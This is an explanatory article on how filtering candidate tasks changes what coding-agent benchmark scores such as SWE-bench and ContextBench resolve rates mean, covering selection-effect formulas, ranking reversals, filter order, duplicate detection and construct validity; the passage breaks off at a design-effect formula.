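# How Filtering the Task Pool Affects What Coding-Agent Benchmarks Measure

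## How coding agents are tested and what makes a test valid

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit code and run commands to carry out a programming job from a written request. Claude Code and Codex are widely used examples. Researchers and companies compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with an automatic check. The usual score is the resolve rate, the share of tasks on which all the tests pass after the agent changes the code.

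Many of these tasks come from the public records of open-source projects. Benchmark builders collect thousands of past code changes and turn them into candidate tasks. They then discard most of them, removing duplicates, tasks that nobody or everybody could solve, and tasks with bad descriptions or tests. People cite an agent's score on the remaining tasks as a measure of how well it programs, but this leaves open which tasks the score applies to.

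### From a GitHub issue to a resolve rate

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that many later benchmarks follow. Its 2,294 tasks come from twelve Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. An issue on GitHub is a bug report or feature request. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the maintainers merge if they accept it. When a merged pull request resolves an issue and changes the project's tests, the issue provides the problem, the code change provides a solution, and the tests provide a way to check other solutions.

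One of the tasks comes from astropy, a library for astronomers. A user reported that the library's reader for QDP files, a plain-text table format, accepted only uppercase commands. A file containing the line "read serr 1 2" crashed the reader, although the QDP program ignores case and many people type such files by hand. The agent receives the text of this report and a copy of the repository from just before the fix. It does not see the developers' fix or the tests that came with it.

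The developers' change, known as the reference patch, alters two lines. It makes the pattern for recognising lines ignore case and does the same for the word "NO", which marks a missing value. Claude 2, one of the models in the original experiments, altered one line, changing the command pattern from capitals to lowercase. The user's line now matches, but a line with the command in capitals no longer does.

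Two groups of tests determine whether an agent's patch succeeds. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is applied. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after, and check that the agent's patch hasn't broken anything that already worked. The astropy task, which Claude 2 failed, has one fail-to-pass test and eight pass-to-pass tests, and all nine must pass. The grading script restores the old repository, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the test files. A patch that will not apply scores zero, and a test missing from the log counts as a failure.

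The rule gives no partial credit. In one experiment, the models received the files that the reference patch edits. Claude 2 produced 1,078 patches that applied, of which 110 resolved their task. Another 26 passed every fail-to-pass test but failed overall because they broke something else. The rule also relies heavily on few tests, since the median SWE-bench task has only one fail-to-pass test. In the astropy case, the user complained about commands and never mentioned "NO". An agent that fixed only the commands would have done what the user asked, but whether it passed would depend on whether the hidden test file contained a lowercase "no".

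If r is 1 for a resolved task and 0 for any other, the resolve rate over N tasks is (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N. Every task counts the same, so the mix of tasks is part of the result. Django, a web framework, supplies 850 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks, or 37%; Flask, a smaller framework, supplies 11. Claude 2, again with the right files in hand, resolved 6.2% of the Django tasks and 1.9% of the 386 tasks from the algebra system SymPy, for an overall rate of 4.8%. With more SymPy and less Django, the same model would have scored lower. (Scores have risen enormously since 2023: Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, put headline figures on a screened subset of SWE-bench above 70%. The arithmetic is unchanged.)

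### Why builders discard tasks

Developers wrote these issues as messages to colleagues rather than as exam questions, and those colleagues know the project, can ask what a sentence meant and can settle the details during review. Jimenez and colleagues warn that the raw material can be "noisy, ad-hoc, or poorly documented". The clearest example is a test that calls a function by a name the developer invented while writing the fix. The issue was written before the name existed, so an agent or a human could match it only by luck. Jimenez and colleagues removed such tasks by searching the pre-fix test logs for the errors that a missing name produces. Of the 93,139 pull requests they started with, 11,407 had been merged, were linked to an issue and touched test files, and 2,294 of those also passed the installation, execution and log checks.

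Filters fall into three kinds:

- Duplicate filters remove tasks that repeat other tasks, or that a model may have met in training.
- Solvability checks remove tasks that nobody could complete as stated, while difficulty filters keep or remove tasks according to how often agents solve them or how large a change they need.
- Quality filters remove tasks with faulty descriptions, tests or annotations, as when human engineers screened out vague issues and overly strict tests to make SWE-bench Verified, a step that *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) outlines.

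A single procedure can include all three. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, built a benchmark from recorded sessions between users and coding agents. They selected 300 candidates to match the mix of real requests, then had a language model vote five times on whether to keep each one. Human reviewers decided the close cases, and the final benchmark has 129 tasks. The rules excluded requests whose context nobody could recover, requests that another task already covered, and trivial edits. Nobody can grade a request without its context, and a duplicate adds little information. Trivial edits, however, are real work that people ask for, and they were excluded because they would not separate strong agents from weak ones.

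### Ability, population, pool and retained set

Talk about benchmark scores tends to run four things together.

- The ability of interest is what someone wants to know about an agent, for example whether it can do software engineering. It is not a set of tasks.
- The population of real work is all the jobs that some group of people would give to an agent.
- The candidate pool is everything the builders collected before the filters under discussion. For SWE-bench that means 93,139 pull requests if the whole selection is at issue, and 11,407 candidate tasks if only the execution checks are.
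- The retained set is what survived, here 2,294 tasks. The resolve rate is a fact about this set and, strictly, about nothing else.

Drawing wider conclusions from a benchmark score means generalizing from the retained set to the pool, from the pool to the population, or from tasks of any sort to an ability, and each step needs its own support. Random sampling would make the first step easy. In the SWE-bench experiments, Jimenez and colleagues also scored a random quarter of the tasks to limit costs. Claude 2's rate rose from 1.96% on the full set to 2.27% on the quarter in one set-up and fell from 4.80% to 4.01% in another, as can happen by chance. They also released SWE-bench Lite, 300 tasks chosen to be more self-contained and to focus on functional bug fixes. All six models they compared scored higher on Lite than on the full benchmark, with Claude 2 at 3.00% against 1.97%. The counts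 are tiny (3.00% of 300 is nine tasks), but a filter for self-contained tasks would be expected to raise scores.

Benchmarks select items by rule more often than at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 46.2% picked at least some of their items by specified criteria, while 17.1% used some random sampling.

### What it means for a score to be valid

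Psychologists use the term "construct" for an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly, such as reading comprehension or skill in software engineering. Construct validity is the extent to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to how someone interprets a score, not to the test itself. For example, the same number could be used to claim that an agent resolves 60% of a set of 2,294 Python issues or that it can do 60% of a software engineer's job. The first claim needs little more than a sound grading script, but the second needs evidence that the issues resemble the job.

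Content validity concerns whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the construct. A software engineering benchmark with bug fixes and new features but no code review has a gap in its content, however well each task works. Judging coverage requires a stated construct, but Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) had to infer one for most of the current benchmarks they examined in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*.

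Messick named two threats to construct validity. The first, construct underrepresentation, means that the test is too narrow. SWE-bench accepts only pull requests that changed test files, so it leaves out bugs that developers fixed without writing a test, and its scores are weak evidence about work on poorly tested code. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, means that scores rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the construct. It can make a task too hard, as when a hidden test calls a function whose name no one could guess, or too easy, as when the issue contains the finished fix and the agent need only copy it.

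What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim, and Messick called the matter "tricky and contentious". One SWE-bench issue, from the documentation generator Sphinx, includes a snippet of the code that the person who reported the bug suspected. Users often provide such snippets, so this is ordinary help if the claim is about repairing code from real bug reports, but it gives away part of the answer if the claim is about locating faults in a large codebase. The software around the model raises a similar problem. Gorinova and colleagues list public results for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, that range from 58.0% to 79.8% depending on which agent software drove the model. Anyone who reads the score as a property of the model has to treat that 22-point difference as noise, whereas a company choosing a complete agent wants the score to reflect it.

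A single filter can reduce one of Messick's two threats to validity and worsen the other. Discarding tasks with unguessable names removes irrelevant difficulty. But if such tasks come mostly from large new features, where developers coin many names, the filter also leaves fewer of those features in the benchmark, so the score covers a narrower range of work.

There is also no single correct mix of tasks. Messick allowed the importance of parts of a field to be judged either by what people in it actually do or by what distinguishes its experts. The trivial edits that Shi and colleagues excluded matter by the first standard, because they are common, but hardly matter by the second. Both standards are defensible, but they support different interpretations of the score.

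### How real sessions differ from benchmark tasks

A benchmark can differ from real work even before anyone filters its tasks. A pool of merged pull requests contains only work that ended in a merged code change. It excludes developers' requests for an agent to explain a module, write a plan or review code, because those requests leave no merged pull request to collect.

*Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) measured what engineers ask coding agents to do. The study used 4,782 sessions, with roughly 14,000 user messages, from the coding agent in JetBrains programming tools. A language model assigned each message to one of 16 types, and the study ran the same classifier on SWE-Bench Pro, a later issue-derived benchmark.

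| Type of request | SWE-Bench Pro tasks | Messages in real sessions |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 54.7% | 18.9% |
| Bug fix | 39.1% | 25.9% |
| Both together | 93.8% | 44.8% |

The remaining messages included general programming questions, questions about the project's own code, planning, review, refactoring and requests to run something. The form also differed. About half of the sessions had a single message, but a third had three or more, and users often switched from one type of request to another. Opening messages averaged 31 words, compared with 195 for issue texts in the original SWE-bench.

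The table compares real sessions with a finished benchmark rather than a raw pool, so the 93.8% reflects both what the builders could collect and what they later removed. The table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each. The units also differ. A developer chasing one bug may report it, ask a question and then have the agent run the tests, which makes three types of message but only one job. Counting messages makes real work look more varied than counting jobs would. Slinko and colleagues had no human-labelled set to check their labels against, and three classifier models agreed on 76.1% of labels on average. Errors on that scale could move the shares by many percentage points, though probably not by the 49 that separate the two columns.

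Shi and colleagues found a similar contrast in other data. Their 14,603 coding sessions from June and July 2026 were spread over a wider range of activities than SWE-bench tasks, which concentrate on debugging. Their labels are also incomplete, since about half of all the traffic they collected, coding or not, has no activity type.

Real work also varies between groups of users. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions between real users and coding agents, the most common specific request was to understand existing code, at 18.2% of prompts, ahead of debugging at 12.1%. Slinko and colleagues ran their own classifier over three public collections, including *SWE-chat*, and found a visibly different mix of requests in each. They conclude that no benchmark can be realistic for everyone and that builders should name the users they have in mind. That seems right, and it means that "the population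 of real work" is undefined until someone specifies the users.

Changing how a task is presented does not necessarily change the score. Slinko and colleagues split 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into successive messages, which is closer to how people talk to an agent. The agents' costs roughly doubled, but resolve rates did not consistently rise or fall across four models, in a pilot with three runs per condition and no significance tests. Adding kinds of work that a benchmark lacks is harder. The same team added questions about the repository to 255 of the tasks, and the four models answered between 69.8% and 83.0% of the questions correctly, as judged by another model. The team writes that it is still unclear how to automatically check answers to planning and code review tasks.

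## How a chain of filters changes which tasks a score describes

Filtering candidate tasks can change every agent's score, even when benchmark builders choose which tasks to keep without looking at any agent's results. An agent's score changes whenever the kept tasks are easier or harder for it than the discarded ones. A short formula gives the size of the change, and a two-agent version shows when a filter reverses their ranking.

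### The selection effect

As before, rᵢ is 1 if the agent passes task i and 0 if it fails, so its score on the candidate pool is the mean of r. Let kᵢ be 1 if the filter keeps the task and 0 if it discards it. The retention rate, written ρ, is the mean of k. The score on the retained set is the number of kept tasks that the agent passes, divided by the number of kept tasks:

retained score = Σ rᵢkᵢ / Σ kᵢ = mean(rk) / ρ

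Subtracting the pool score gives the selection effect:

mean(rk) / ρ − mean(r) = [mean(rk) − mean(r) × mean(k)] / ρ = Cov(r, k) / ρ

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of passing and being kept. It is positive if the filter tends to keep tasks that the agent passes, negative if it tends to keep tasks that the agent fails, and zero if passing and being kept are unrelated.

The pool score is also a weighted average of the retained and discarded scores, so the selection effect can take a second form:

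selection effect = (1 − ρ) × (score on retained set − score on discarded set)

If a filter keeps half the pool, and an agent scores 50% on the kept half and 70% on the discarded half, the filter lowers the agent's score from 60% to 50%.

The effect grows quickly as builders discard more tasks. For an agent that passes half the pool, it equals the correlation between r and k, times 0.5, times √((1 − ρ) / ρ). With a correlation of 0.1, usually considered weak, a filter that keeps 90% of the tasks moves the score by 1.7 points, and one that keeps 25% moves it by almost 9 points.

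A low retention rate does not by itself imply a large effect on the score. Discarding three quarters of a pool at random, for example, doesn't change the score on average. The retention rate limits how far the pool score can be from the published one, but to calculate the actual difference, someone has to run the agent on the discarded tasks, which builders seldom do. If the discarded pull requests have no tests, someone has to write tests first, because otherwise the agent has nothing to pass or fail.

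### When a filter reverses a ranking

Now take two agents, A and B. Let dᵢ be 1 on tasks that only A passes, −1 on tasks that only B passes, and 0 where both pass or both fail. The mean of d is A's lead. The same algebra gives

lead on retained set − lead on pool = Cov(d, k) / ρ

If A leads B by g on the pool, B leads on the retained set exactly when Cov(d, k) is below −ρg. This happens when the retained set has more tasks that only B passes than tasks that only A passes.

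In an invented example, a pool has 600 small fixes and 400 large changes. Agent A passes 80% of the small fixes and 30% of the large changes. Agent B passes 70% and 40%. One team filters the pool by difficulty and another filters it by quality. Within each kind of task, neither filter favours tasks that A or B passes.

| Set of tasks | Small fixes | Large changes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
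| Candidate pool | 600 | 400 | 60% | 58% |
| After the difficulty filter | 200 | 300 | 50% | 52% |
| After the quality filter | 450 | 100 | 70.9% | 64.5% |

The agents are the same in all three rows. Agent A is ten points better at small fixes and Agent B is ten points better at large changes, so A leads whenever small fixes make up more than half the set. Small fixes make up 60% of the pool, 40% of the difficulty-filtered set and 82% of the quality-filtered set.

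The quality filter is more troubling than the difficulty filter, because a team that filters for difficulty knows it is changing the mix of tasks, while a team that filters for quality may only intend to remove vague descriptions and faulty tests. If tasks that require large changes have more of both problems, the filter removes three quarters of those tasks, and A's lead grows from 2 points to more than 6, although nobody decided to select tasks by size.

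Filtering cannot reverse every ranking. If agent A passes every task that agent B passes, no filter can put B ahead. If A is better on every kind of task, A also stays ahead under a filter that selects tasks within each kind without regard to results. But agents' successes often overlap less than their totals suggest. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied the right files, Claude 2 resolved 110 of the original SWE-bench tasks, and SWE-Llama 13b, a model they had trained for this work, resolved 91. Claude 2 resolved only 42% of SWE-Llama's 91, or about 38. So about 72 tasks were resolved by Claude 2 alone and 53 by SWE-Llama alone, and the other 2,169 did not affect which model led. A filter that happened to drop 20 of those 72, and none of the 53, would have put SWE-Llama ahead.

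In *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), the ranking of two models reverses between two parts of the benchmark. The models ran with the same agent software on 731 public tasks and on 276 tasks from startups' private code. On the public tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scored 41.8%. On the startups' tasks, GPT-5 led by 15.7% to 9.1%. Combining the two parts would put GPT-5 ahead by roughly 34.6% to 33.5%, so people who can use only the public tasks see the opposite order. Claude Sonnet 4's public lead is about seven tasks and may well be chance, while GPT-5's lead of 18 tasks on the smaller set is harder to explain that way. Legal restrictions on releasing the startups' code, rather than the difficulty or quality of the tasks, created this filter.

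Filters can also exaggerate a lead without reversing it. If builders discard only tasks that both agents pass or both fail, A's lead in number of tasks passed stays the same, but the total shrinks. A lead of g on the pool becomes g / ρ when the filter keeps a fraction ρ of the tasks, so a two-point lead becomes four points when the filter keeps half.

### Several filters in a row

When a benchmark applies filters in sequence, the overall retention rate is the product of the stages' retention rates. The final score differs from the pool score by the sum of the stages' selection effects. Each stage's effect is the covariance between a task's score and whether the stage keeps the task, calculated over the tasks entering that stage and divided by the stage's retention rate.

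Suppose a single team applies both invented filters. The difficulty filter keeps a third of the small fixes and three quarters of the large changes. The quality filter keeps three quarters of the small fixes and a quarter of the large changes. If the two filters' decisions are independent within each kind of task, 150 small fixes and 75 large changes survive both. A scores about 63% on these 225 tasks and B scores 60%. These are close to their scores on the full pool, although the filters have removed more than three quarters of the tasks.

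| Order of filters | Tasks remaining | Agent A's score |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, then quality | 1,000 → 500 → 225 | 60% → 50% → 63.3% |
| Quality, then difficulty | 1,000 → 550 → 225 | 60% → 70.9% → 63.3% |

Both orders leave the same 225 tasks, because each filter applies a fixed pass-or-fail rule to each task and a task must pass both. But the order changes the effect attributed to each filter. The difficulty filter removes 500 tasks and lowers A's score by 10 points when it runs first, and removes 325 tasks and lowers the score by 7.6 points when it runs second. A published count such as "500 tasks removed for difficulty" therefore depends partly on where the filter runs in the chain, since some of those tasks would also have failed the quality check.

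### When the order changes the final set

Order starts to affect the final set when a decision about one task depends on which other tasks are still there.

The order of filters can change which tasks remain, most simply when one filter ranks tasks by difficulty. Suppose a pool has ten tasks, numbered from 1 (easiest) to 10 (hardest), and tasks 2, 8, 9 and 10 have faulty tests. If a team keeps the five hardest tasks and then removes the faulty ones, only tasks 6 and 7 remain. Removing the faulty tasks first and then keeping the five hardest leaves tasks 3 to 7, which make a larger and easier benchmark. This matters in practice because the tasks that look hardest may be hard only because their tests are broken.

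Duplicate filters have a similar problem when they keep one task from each group of duplicates. If two tasks describe the same bug and only one has sound tests, a team that removes duplicates first may keep the faulty copy and then discard it in the quality check. The benchmark then omits the bug even though the pool contained a usable version of it.

The order of filters can also matter when one of them has a quota. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, ran a fairly small model, Qwen 3.8 27B, three times on each task. It discarded tasks that the model solved every time, unless that would leave a language with fewer than 15 tasks. Later validation removed another 35 tasks. The final 202 tasks include 12 to 27 per language, so at least one language ended up below the minimum. If validation had come first, the quota would have kept more easy tasks in any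 language that needed them to reach 15 and had them available, and the scores for those languages would probably have been higher.

Benchmark builders often order their filters to save money. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure at Meta that turns developers' requests to a coding assistant into benchmark tasks. Each task consists of the developer's own prompt, the code change that Meta merged as a result, and tests that fail without that change. The agent does not see the change. Finding these tests is expensive because a test in Meta's enormous shared repository can also fail when a machine runs out of memory or a sandbox does not start.

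The team's first version ran each candidate test once without the developer's change, kept the tests that failed, and only then checked whether they were related to the change. Some tests had failed only because of infrastructure faults. They later passed even when the agent had changed nothing, which raised every agent's score. Repeated runs would have caught these faults, but were too slow and costly to do for every candidate.

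The revised version starts with the checks that use the fewest resources. A language model reads each prompt and discards requests that tests cannot judge, such as questions about code or changes to documentation. A second language-model check removes tests unrelated to the code change. The remaining tests run three times on the old code. The first two runs are warm-ups, and a test counts only if it fails on the third.

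Jha and colleagues compared the two orders on one source pool, with repeated test runs at the end of both. The old order produced 108 tasks and the new one 132. The new order kept 95 of the old tasks, dropped 13 and added 37, including tasks in Kotlin, Swift and TypeScript, which the old set lacked. It kept all of the old fixes to types, builds and code style, but only 60% of the tasks that asked an agent to remove dead code. Deleting unused code rarely makes a failing test pass, which gives the relevance check little evidence.

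The new version changes the order of the checks and also omits the single early test run, so the comparison mixes the effects of both changes. Because 13 of the 108 tasks did not survive, at least one check must have given a different answer the second time. If every check were a fixed yes-or-no rule, removing one could only add tasks. Test runs vary, and the relevance check evaluates all the candidate tests for a change together, so a different list can change the result for the same test.

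The 132 tasks form a benchmark called Harvest, on which five models scored between 42.9% and 58.2%. The top three were within about one percentage point of each other, which is one or two tasks. The two orders disagree about 50 tasks, more than enough to rearrange those three models. (Jha and colleagues advise against choosing between the three on these scores anyway, because repeated runs of the same model differ by as much.)

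When a check that takes little compute comes first, the tasks it wrongly discards also never reach the later checks. Human reviewers looked at a sample of 50 prompts that the first language model had classed as untestable and judged ten to be testable. Five of these were requests such as "Can you add some logs", which the model had misclassified as investigations rather than code changes. In a sample of 50 prompts that the model had let through, only three were untestable. The model therefore errs towards discarding good tasks, which protects the reliability of the score but narrows what it covers. Jha and colleagues expect the surviving tasks to be cleaner and better specified than Meta's production work as a whole.

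### ContextBench, from 4,497 tasks to 1,136

*ContextBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a useful case because it gives a count for every filtering stage. The benchmark tests whether agents find the relevant code before they try to fix an issue. Experienced developers marked the parts of each repository that someone would need to see, and the benchmark compares these with the parts an agent looked at. It also reports the ordinary resolve rate.

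The builders took tasks from four existing benchmarks: 500 from SWE-bench Verified, 1,632 from Multi-SWE-bench, 500 from part of SWE-PolyBench and 1,865 from SWE-Bench Pro. They then filtered the combined pool in four stages.

| Stage | Tasks remaining | Kept at this stage | Share of pool remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined pool | 4,497 | – | 100% |
| Exact duplicates removed | 3,981 | 88.5% | 88.5% |
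| Near-duplicates removed | 3,100 | 77.9% | 68.9% |
| Difficult tasks selected | 1,500 | 48.4% | 33.4% |
| Manual review | 1,136 | 75.7% | 25.3% |

The chain kept about a quarter of the pool. The difficulty filter made the largest cut, favouring tasks that few agents had solved and whose reference patches touched many or widely scattered files. Selecting tasks because agents failed them more or less guarantees a negative covariance between selection and passing, at least for agents like those on the leaderboards. The two duplicate stages together removed 1,397 tasks, which could raise or lower scores.

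The published comparison of models covers an even smaller set, a Lite version of 500 tasks that Li and colleagues chose from the 1,136 using the same three aspects of difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 53.0% of these, GPT-5 47.2%, Devstral 2 40.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.4%. These scores describe 11% of the combined pool, after two rounds of selection for difficulty.

The main text and the appendix disagree about some of the stages, although the counts look complete. The main text describes the final stage as a search for tasks that only appear difficult, such as renaming a variable across many files, and says that annotation began once 1,136 tasks remained. According to the appendix, the final stage kept tasks whose annotations were complete and precise. The first filter removes large but mechanical changes, while the second might remove tasks in sprawling codebases, where annotators working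 under a time limit were more likely to miss something. Without knowing which filter removed the 364 tasks, a reader cannot guess even the direction of the selection effect. The appendix also gives the final size as "1.2k", although 1,136 rounds to 1.1k.

The word "dispersion" also has two meanings. In the main text, it is the distance between edited places in the repository, a property of the reference patch. In the appendix, a task has low dispersion if models of different strength perform about equally well on it. Discarding those tasks would widen the gaps between models' scores, as removing tasks on which two agents agree does, but discarding tasks with tightly clustered edits would not necessarily do so.

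One difficulty rule, given in the appendix, excludes tasks with fewer than four separate pieces of code in the annotated context. In the main text, however, annotation comes after the selection for difficulty, so the rule seems to need information that did not yet exist. At the average of 40 minutes per task that Li and colleagues report, annotating all 3,100 tasks would have taken more than 2,000 hours, compared with about 760 for the final set. The rule may instead refer to pieces of code in the reference patch, which were available from the start.

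Whether the order of the stages mattered also depends on which account is right. According to the main text, the builders ranked tasks by difficulty and selected 1,500. If they took the top 1,500, reviewing tasks manually before the cut would have let in 364 lower-ranked tasks, making the benchmark larger and somewhat easier. The appendix instead describes exclusion rules. If those rules were fixed, moving the review would have changed only the counts at each stage.

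The four sources have too few public tasks to account for the 3,981 that supposedly remained after the first stage. Deng and colleagues released only 731 of the 1,865 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. They kept the 276 tasks from startups private and are holding back another 858 to check for overfitting. With only the public tasks, the four sources add up to 500 + 1,632 + 500 + 731 = 3,363. For 3,981 to be correct, the pool must have included at least 618 private tasks.

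The ContextBench team may have had access to the 858 held-back tasks, but its difficulty filter used results from public leaderboards, and Deng and colleagues had published no results for those tasks. The team's Hugging Face page, *Contextbench*, lists a copy of SWE-Bench Pro with 731 rows, last updated in December 2025. The project's code repository, EuniAI's *ContextBench*, repeats the final figure of 1,136 but gives no counts for the individual stages. This is only a discrepancy in the arithmetic, and it may have a simple explanation that nobody has written down. It does affect the retention rate, because if the pool had 3,363 tasks, the chain kept 34% of it, not 25%.

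### The filters behind the sources

The 4,497 tasks had already passed earlier filters. The longest well-documented chain of filters goes back through SWE-bench Verified to the original SWE-bench, where Jimenez and colleagues started with 93,139 pull requests. They kept the 12.2% that had a merged change, a linked issue and changed test files. Of those, 20.1% passed the execution checks, so 2.5% of the original pull requests became tasks.

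Jimenez and colleagues report that installation and test runs generally removed about half of the candidates. That would leave about 5,700, so the checks on the test logs must have removed more than half of those. These checks rejected tasks with no fail-to-pass test and tasks that depended on unguessable names.

The losses differed widely between projects:

| Project | Pull requests | Candidate tasks | Final tasks | Share of pull requests | Share of final tasks |
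|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 | 18.2% | 37.1% |
| SymPy | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| matplotlib | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| astropy | 9,469 | 1,016 | 95 | 10.2% | 4.1% |
| pylint | 3,848 | 787 | 57 | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| All twelve projects | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 | 100% | 100% |

Django and the plotting library matplotlib began with almost the same number of pull requests, but Django ended up with more than four times as many tasks. Django supplies over a third of the benchmark because of the filters, not because anyone chose that share. Its developers link their changes to issues and write tests more often, and more of its candidates passed the execution checks. Compiled code may make projects such as astropy harder to install, but it cannot fully explain the losses at that stage, because pylint is written in Python and lost an even larger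 share of its candidates.

This change in the mix had little effect on Claude 2's score. Claude 2 scored 4.8% on the final tasks when given the right files. Weighting its rates on Django, on SymPy and on the other ten projects by the mix of the 11,407 candidates gives about 4.6%. This calculation assumes that, within each project, the discarded candidates were as easy as the retained ones. If tasks that are hard to install or test are also harder to solve, the difference would be larger, and the counts by project would not show it.

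Larger collections lose tasks for much the same reasons. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) started with 29.5 million pull requests from 145,000 repositories and finished with 32,079 tasks, or about one in 920. Requiring tests made the first big cut, and requiring a linked issue then reduced the pool by nearly a factor of ten. To recover some of that loss, *SWE-rebench V2* also created tasks from pull requests without linked issues, generating each problem statement from the pull request's description and code change.

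SWE-bench Verified adds one more stage, human screening, to the original chain of filters. The screening left 500 tasks, a little over half a percent of the initial pull requests.

*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), from ByteDance, used a similar process for seven other languages. Its builders chose repositories with more than 500 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), at least six months of active maintenance, and code they could build easily. They kept merged pull requests that had a linked issue and changed test files. They then ran the full test suite before and after each fix, and dropped any pull request whose fix made a passing test fail. This left 2,456 candidates, and 68 paid annotators kept 1,632 of them (66%).

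Deng and colleagues filtered SWE-Bench Pro on different grounds. They chose public repositories with licences that discourage companies from training on the code, and they capped each repository at 100 tasks. They say a repository usually contributes at least 50 tasks, but the 18 startup repositories average about 15. They also left out trivial edits of one to ten lines. Human engineers then rewrote the problem statements, added requirements and dropped tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

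A small fix's chance of reaching the ContextBench pool therefore depended heavily on its source. Deng and colleagues count 161 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, out of 500, that need a change of only one or two lines. SWE-Bench Pro, the largest of the four sources, has none that small. The mix of small and large changes in the combined pool depended on how many tasks each source happened to contribute, and ContextBench's own difficulty filter then shifted it further towards large changes.

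## Filters for duplicate and previously seen tasks

*ContextBench* used duplicate filters to remove 1,397 of its 4,497 candidate tasks before selecting for difficulty. Two tasks can overlap in several ways, and a model may also have seen a task during training. These problems are easy to confuse, but they harm a score in different ways.

| Situation | Harm to the score | Filter or remedy |
|---|---|---|
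| One task appears twice in the pool | The task counts twice, and the benchmark looks bigger than it is | Matching identifiers |
| Two tasks have nearly the same description | The same harm if they describe one bug, none if they describe two | Measuring text similarity |
| Different tasks come from one repository | Results rise and fall together, so the score is less certain than it looks | Caps on tasks per repository, or wider error margins |
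| A model saw the task in training | The model may recall the fix instead of working it out | Date cut-offs and memorisation probes |

Double counting usually changes a score very little. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 distinct tasks, 200 of which appear twice, and an agent passes 700 of the 1,000, including 160 of the 200. The agent then scores 860 out of 1,200, or 71.7%, instead of 70%. The copies distort the margin of error more, because they increase the task count by 200 but add almost no information.

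### Matching identifiers

Builders match identifiers by grouping tasks that share a repository name and an issue or pull request number, and they keep one task from each group. In *ContextBench* this step removed 516 tasks. According to the appendix, it also removed tasks with invalid identifiers, so some of the 516 may not have been duplicates.

The method seldom matches two different tasks, but it can miss duplicates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a SymPy pull request that fixed three issues, numbered 17373, 17377 and 18212. SWE-bench Verified labels the task 18199, the pull request's number, and takes its description from issue 18212. If another benchmark labelled the same task by its issue number, the two would not match. A builder who made one task from each issue would get three tasks based on the same code change.

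### Matching descriptions

An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close two vectors a and b are:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *ContextBench* compared all of the roughly 7.9 million pairs among the 3,981 remaining tasks and treated tasks with a similarity above 0.90 as redundant. People then checked borderline cases to avoid removing distinct tasks. This stage removed 881 tasks (22%).

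That is a lot of repetition for a pool with no repeated identifiers. Each remaining task should come from a different pull request. Once developers have fixed a bug, a later pull request normally can't fix it again unless the bug returns or the project applies the same fix to another version. Unless the source benchmarks often label the same pull request differently, many of the 881 were probably different bugs with similar descriptions.

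Issue templates could easily produce such pairs. Many projects ask people to report bugs on a form with headings for the steps to reproduce the bug, the expected result and the software version, so reports of unrelated bugs share a good deal of text. As a rough model, suppose each description's vector is the sum of a template part, the same in both reports, and a content part of equal length at right angles to it. If the content parts of two reports have a similarity of 0.8, as two bugs in one module might, the full descriptions have a similarity of (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.90.

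Real embedding models are not this neatly additive, but template text can mislead language models. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) used a model to sort the sentences of benchmark issues by the information they contained. Leftover template headings led the model to classify lines by heading instead of content, so the team removed the headings before sorting. *ContextBench* mentions no such step.

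The threshold can also miss duplicates when two reports describe the same bug in different words. One user might report that astropy's QDP reader rejects lowercase commands, while another pastes an error message and a file that won't load. If the similarity of the two reports is 0.8, both stay in the pool. The manual check doesn't catch such pairs, because its purpose was to keep tasks that would otherwise have been removed.

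*ContextBench* reports the threshold and the number of tasks before and after filtering. It does not name the embedding model, say how many borderline cases people checked, or estimate what share of the removed tasks were distinct or what share of true duplicates remained. Reading a random 100 of the removed tasks alongside their supposed duplicates would give a fair estimate of the first share. Estimating the second requires pairs known to be the same task, which *RealSWE* could supply. Each of its 381 tasks comes in several versions that share a reference patch but differ in style and in how much information they give the agent. The share of same-task pairs with similarity below 0.90 would show how often the filter misses this kind of rewording.

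Which tasks a filter removes depends on the order in which it processes them as well as on the similarity threshold. Suppose task B has a similarity score above 0.90 with both A and C, but A and C score below 0.90 with each other. With a threshold of 0.90, a program that starts with B removes A and C, while one that starts with A removes only B.

### Why distinct tasks are not independent

After builders have removed every duplicate, many of the remaining tasks still share a codebase. An agent that copes badly with SymPy's conventions will tend to fail many SymPy tasks at once. Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they interview several people in each household, and they correct for it with the design effect:

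design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

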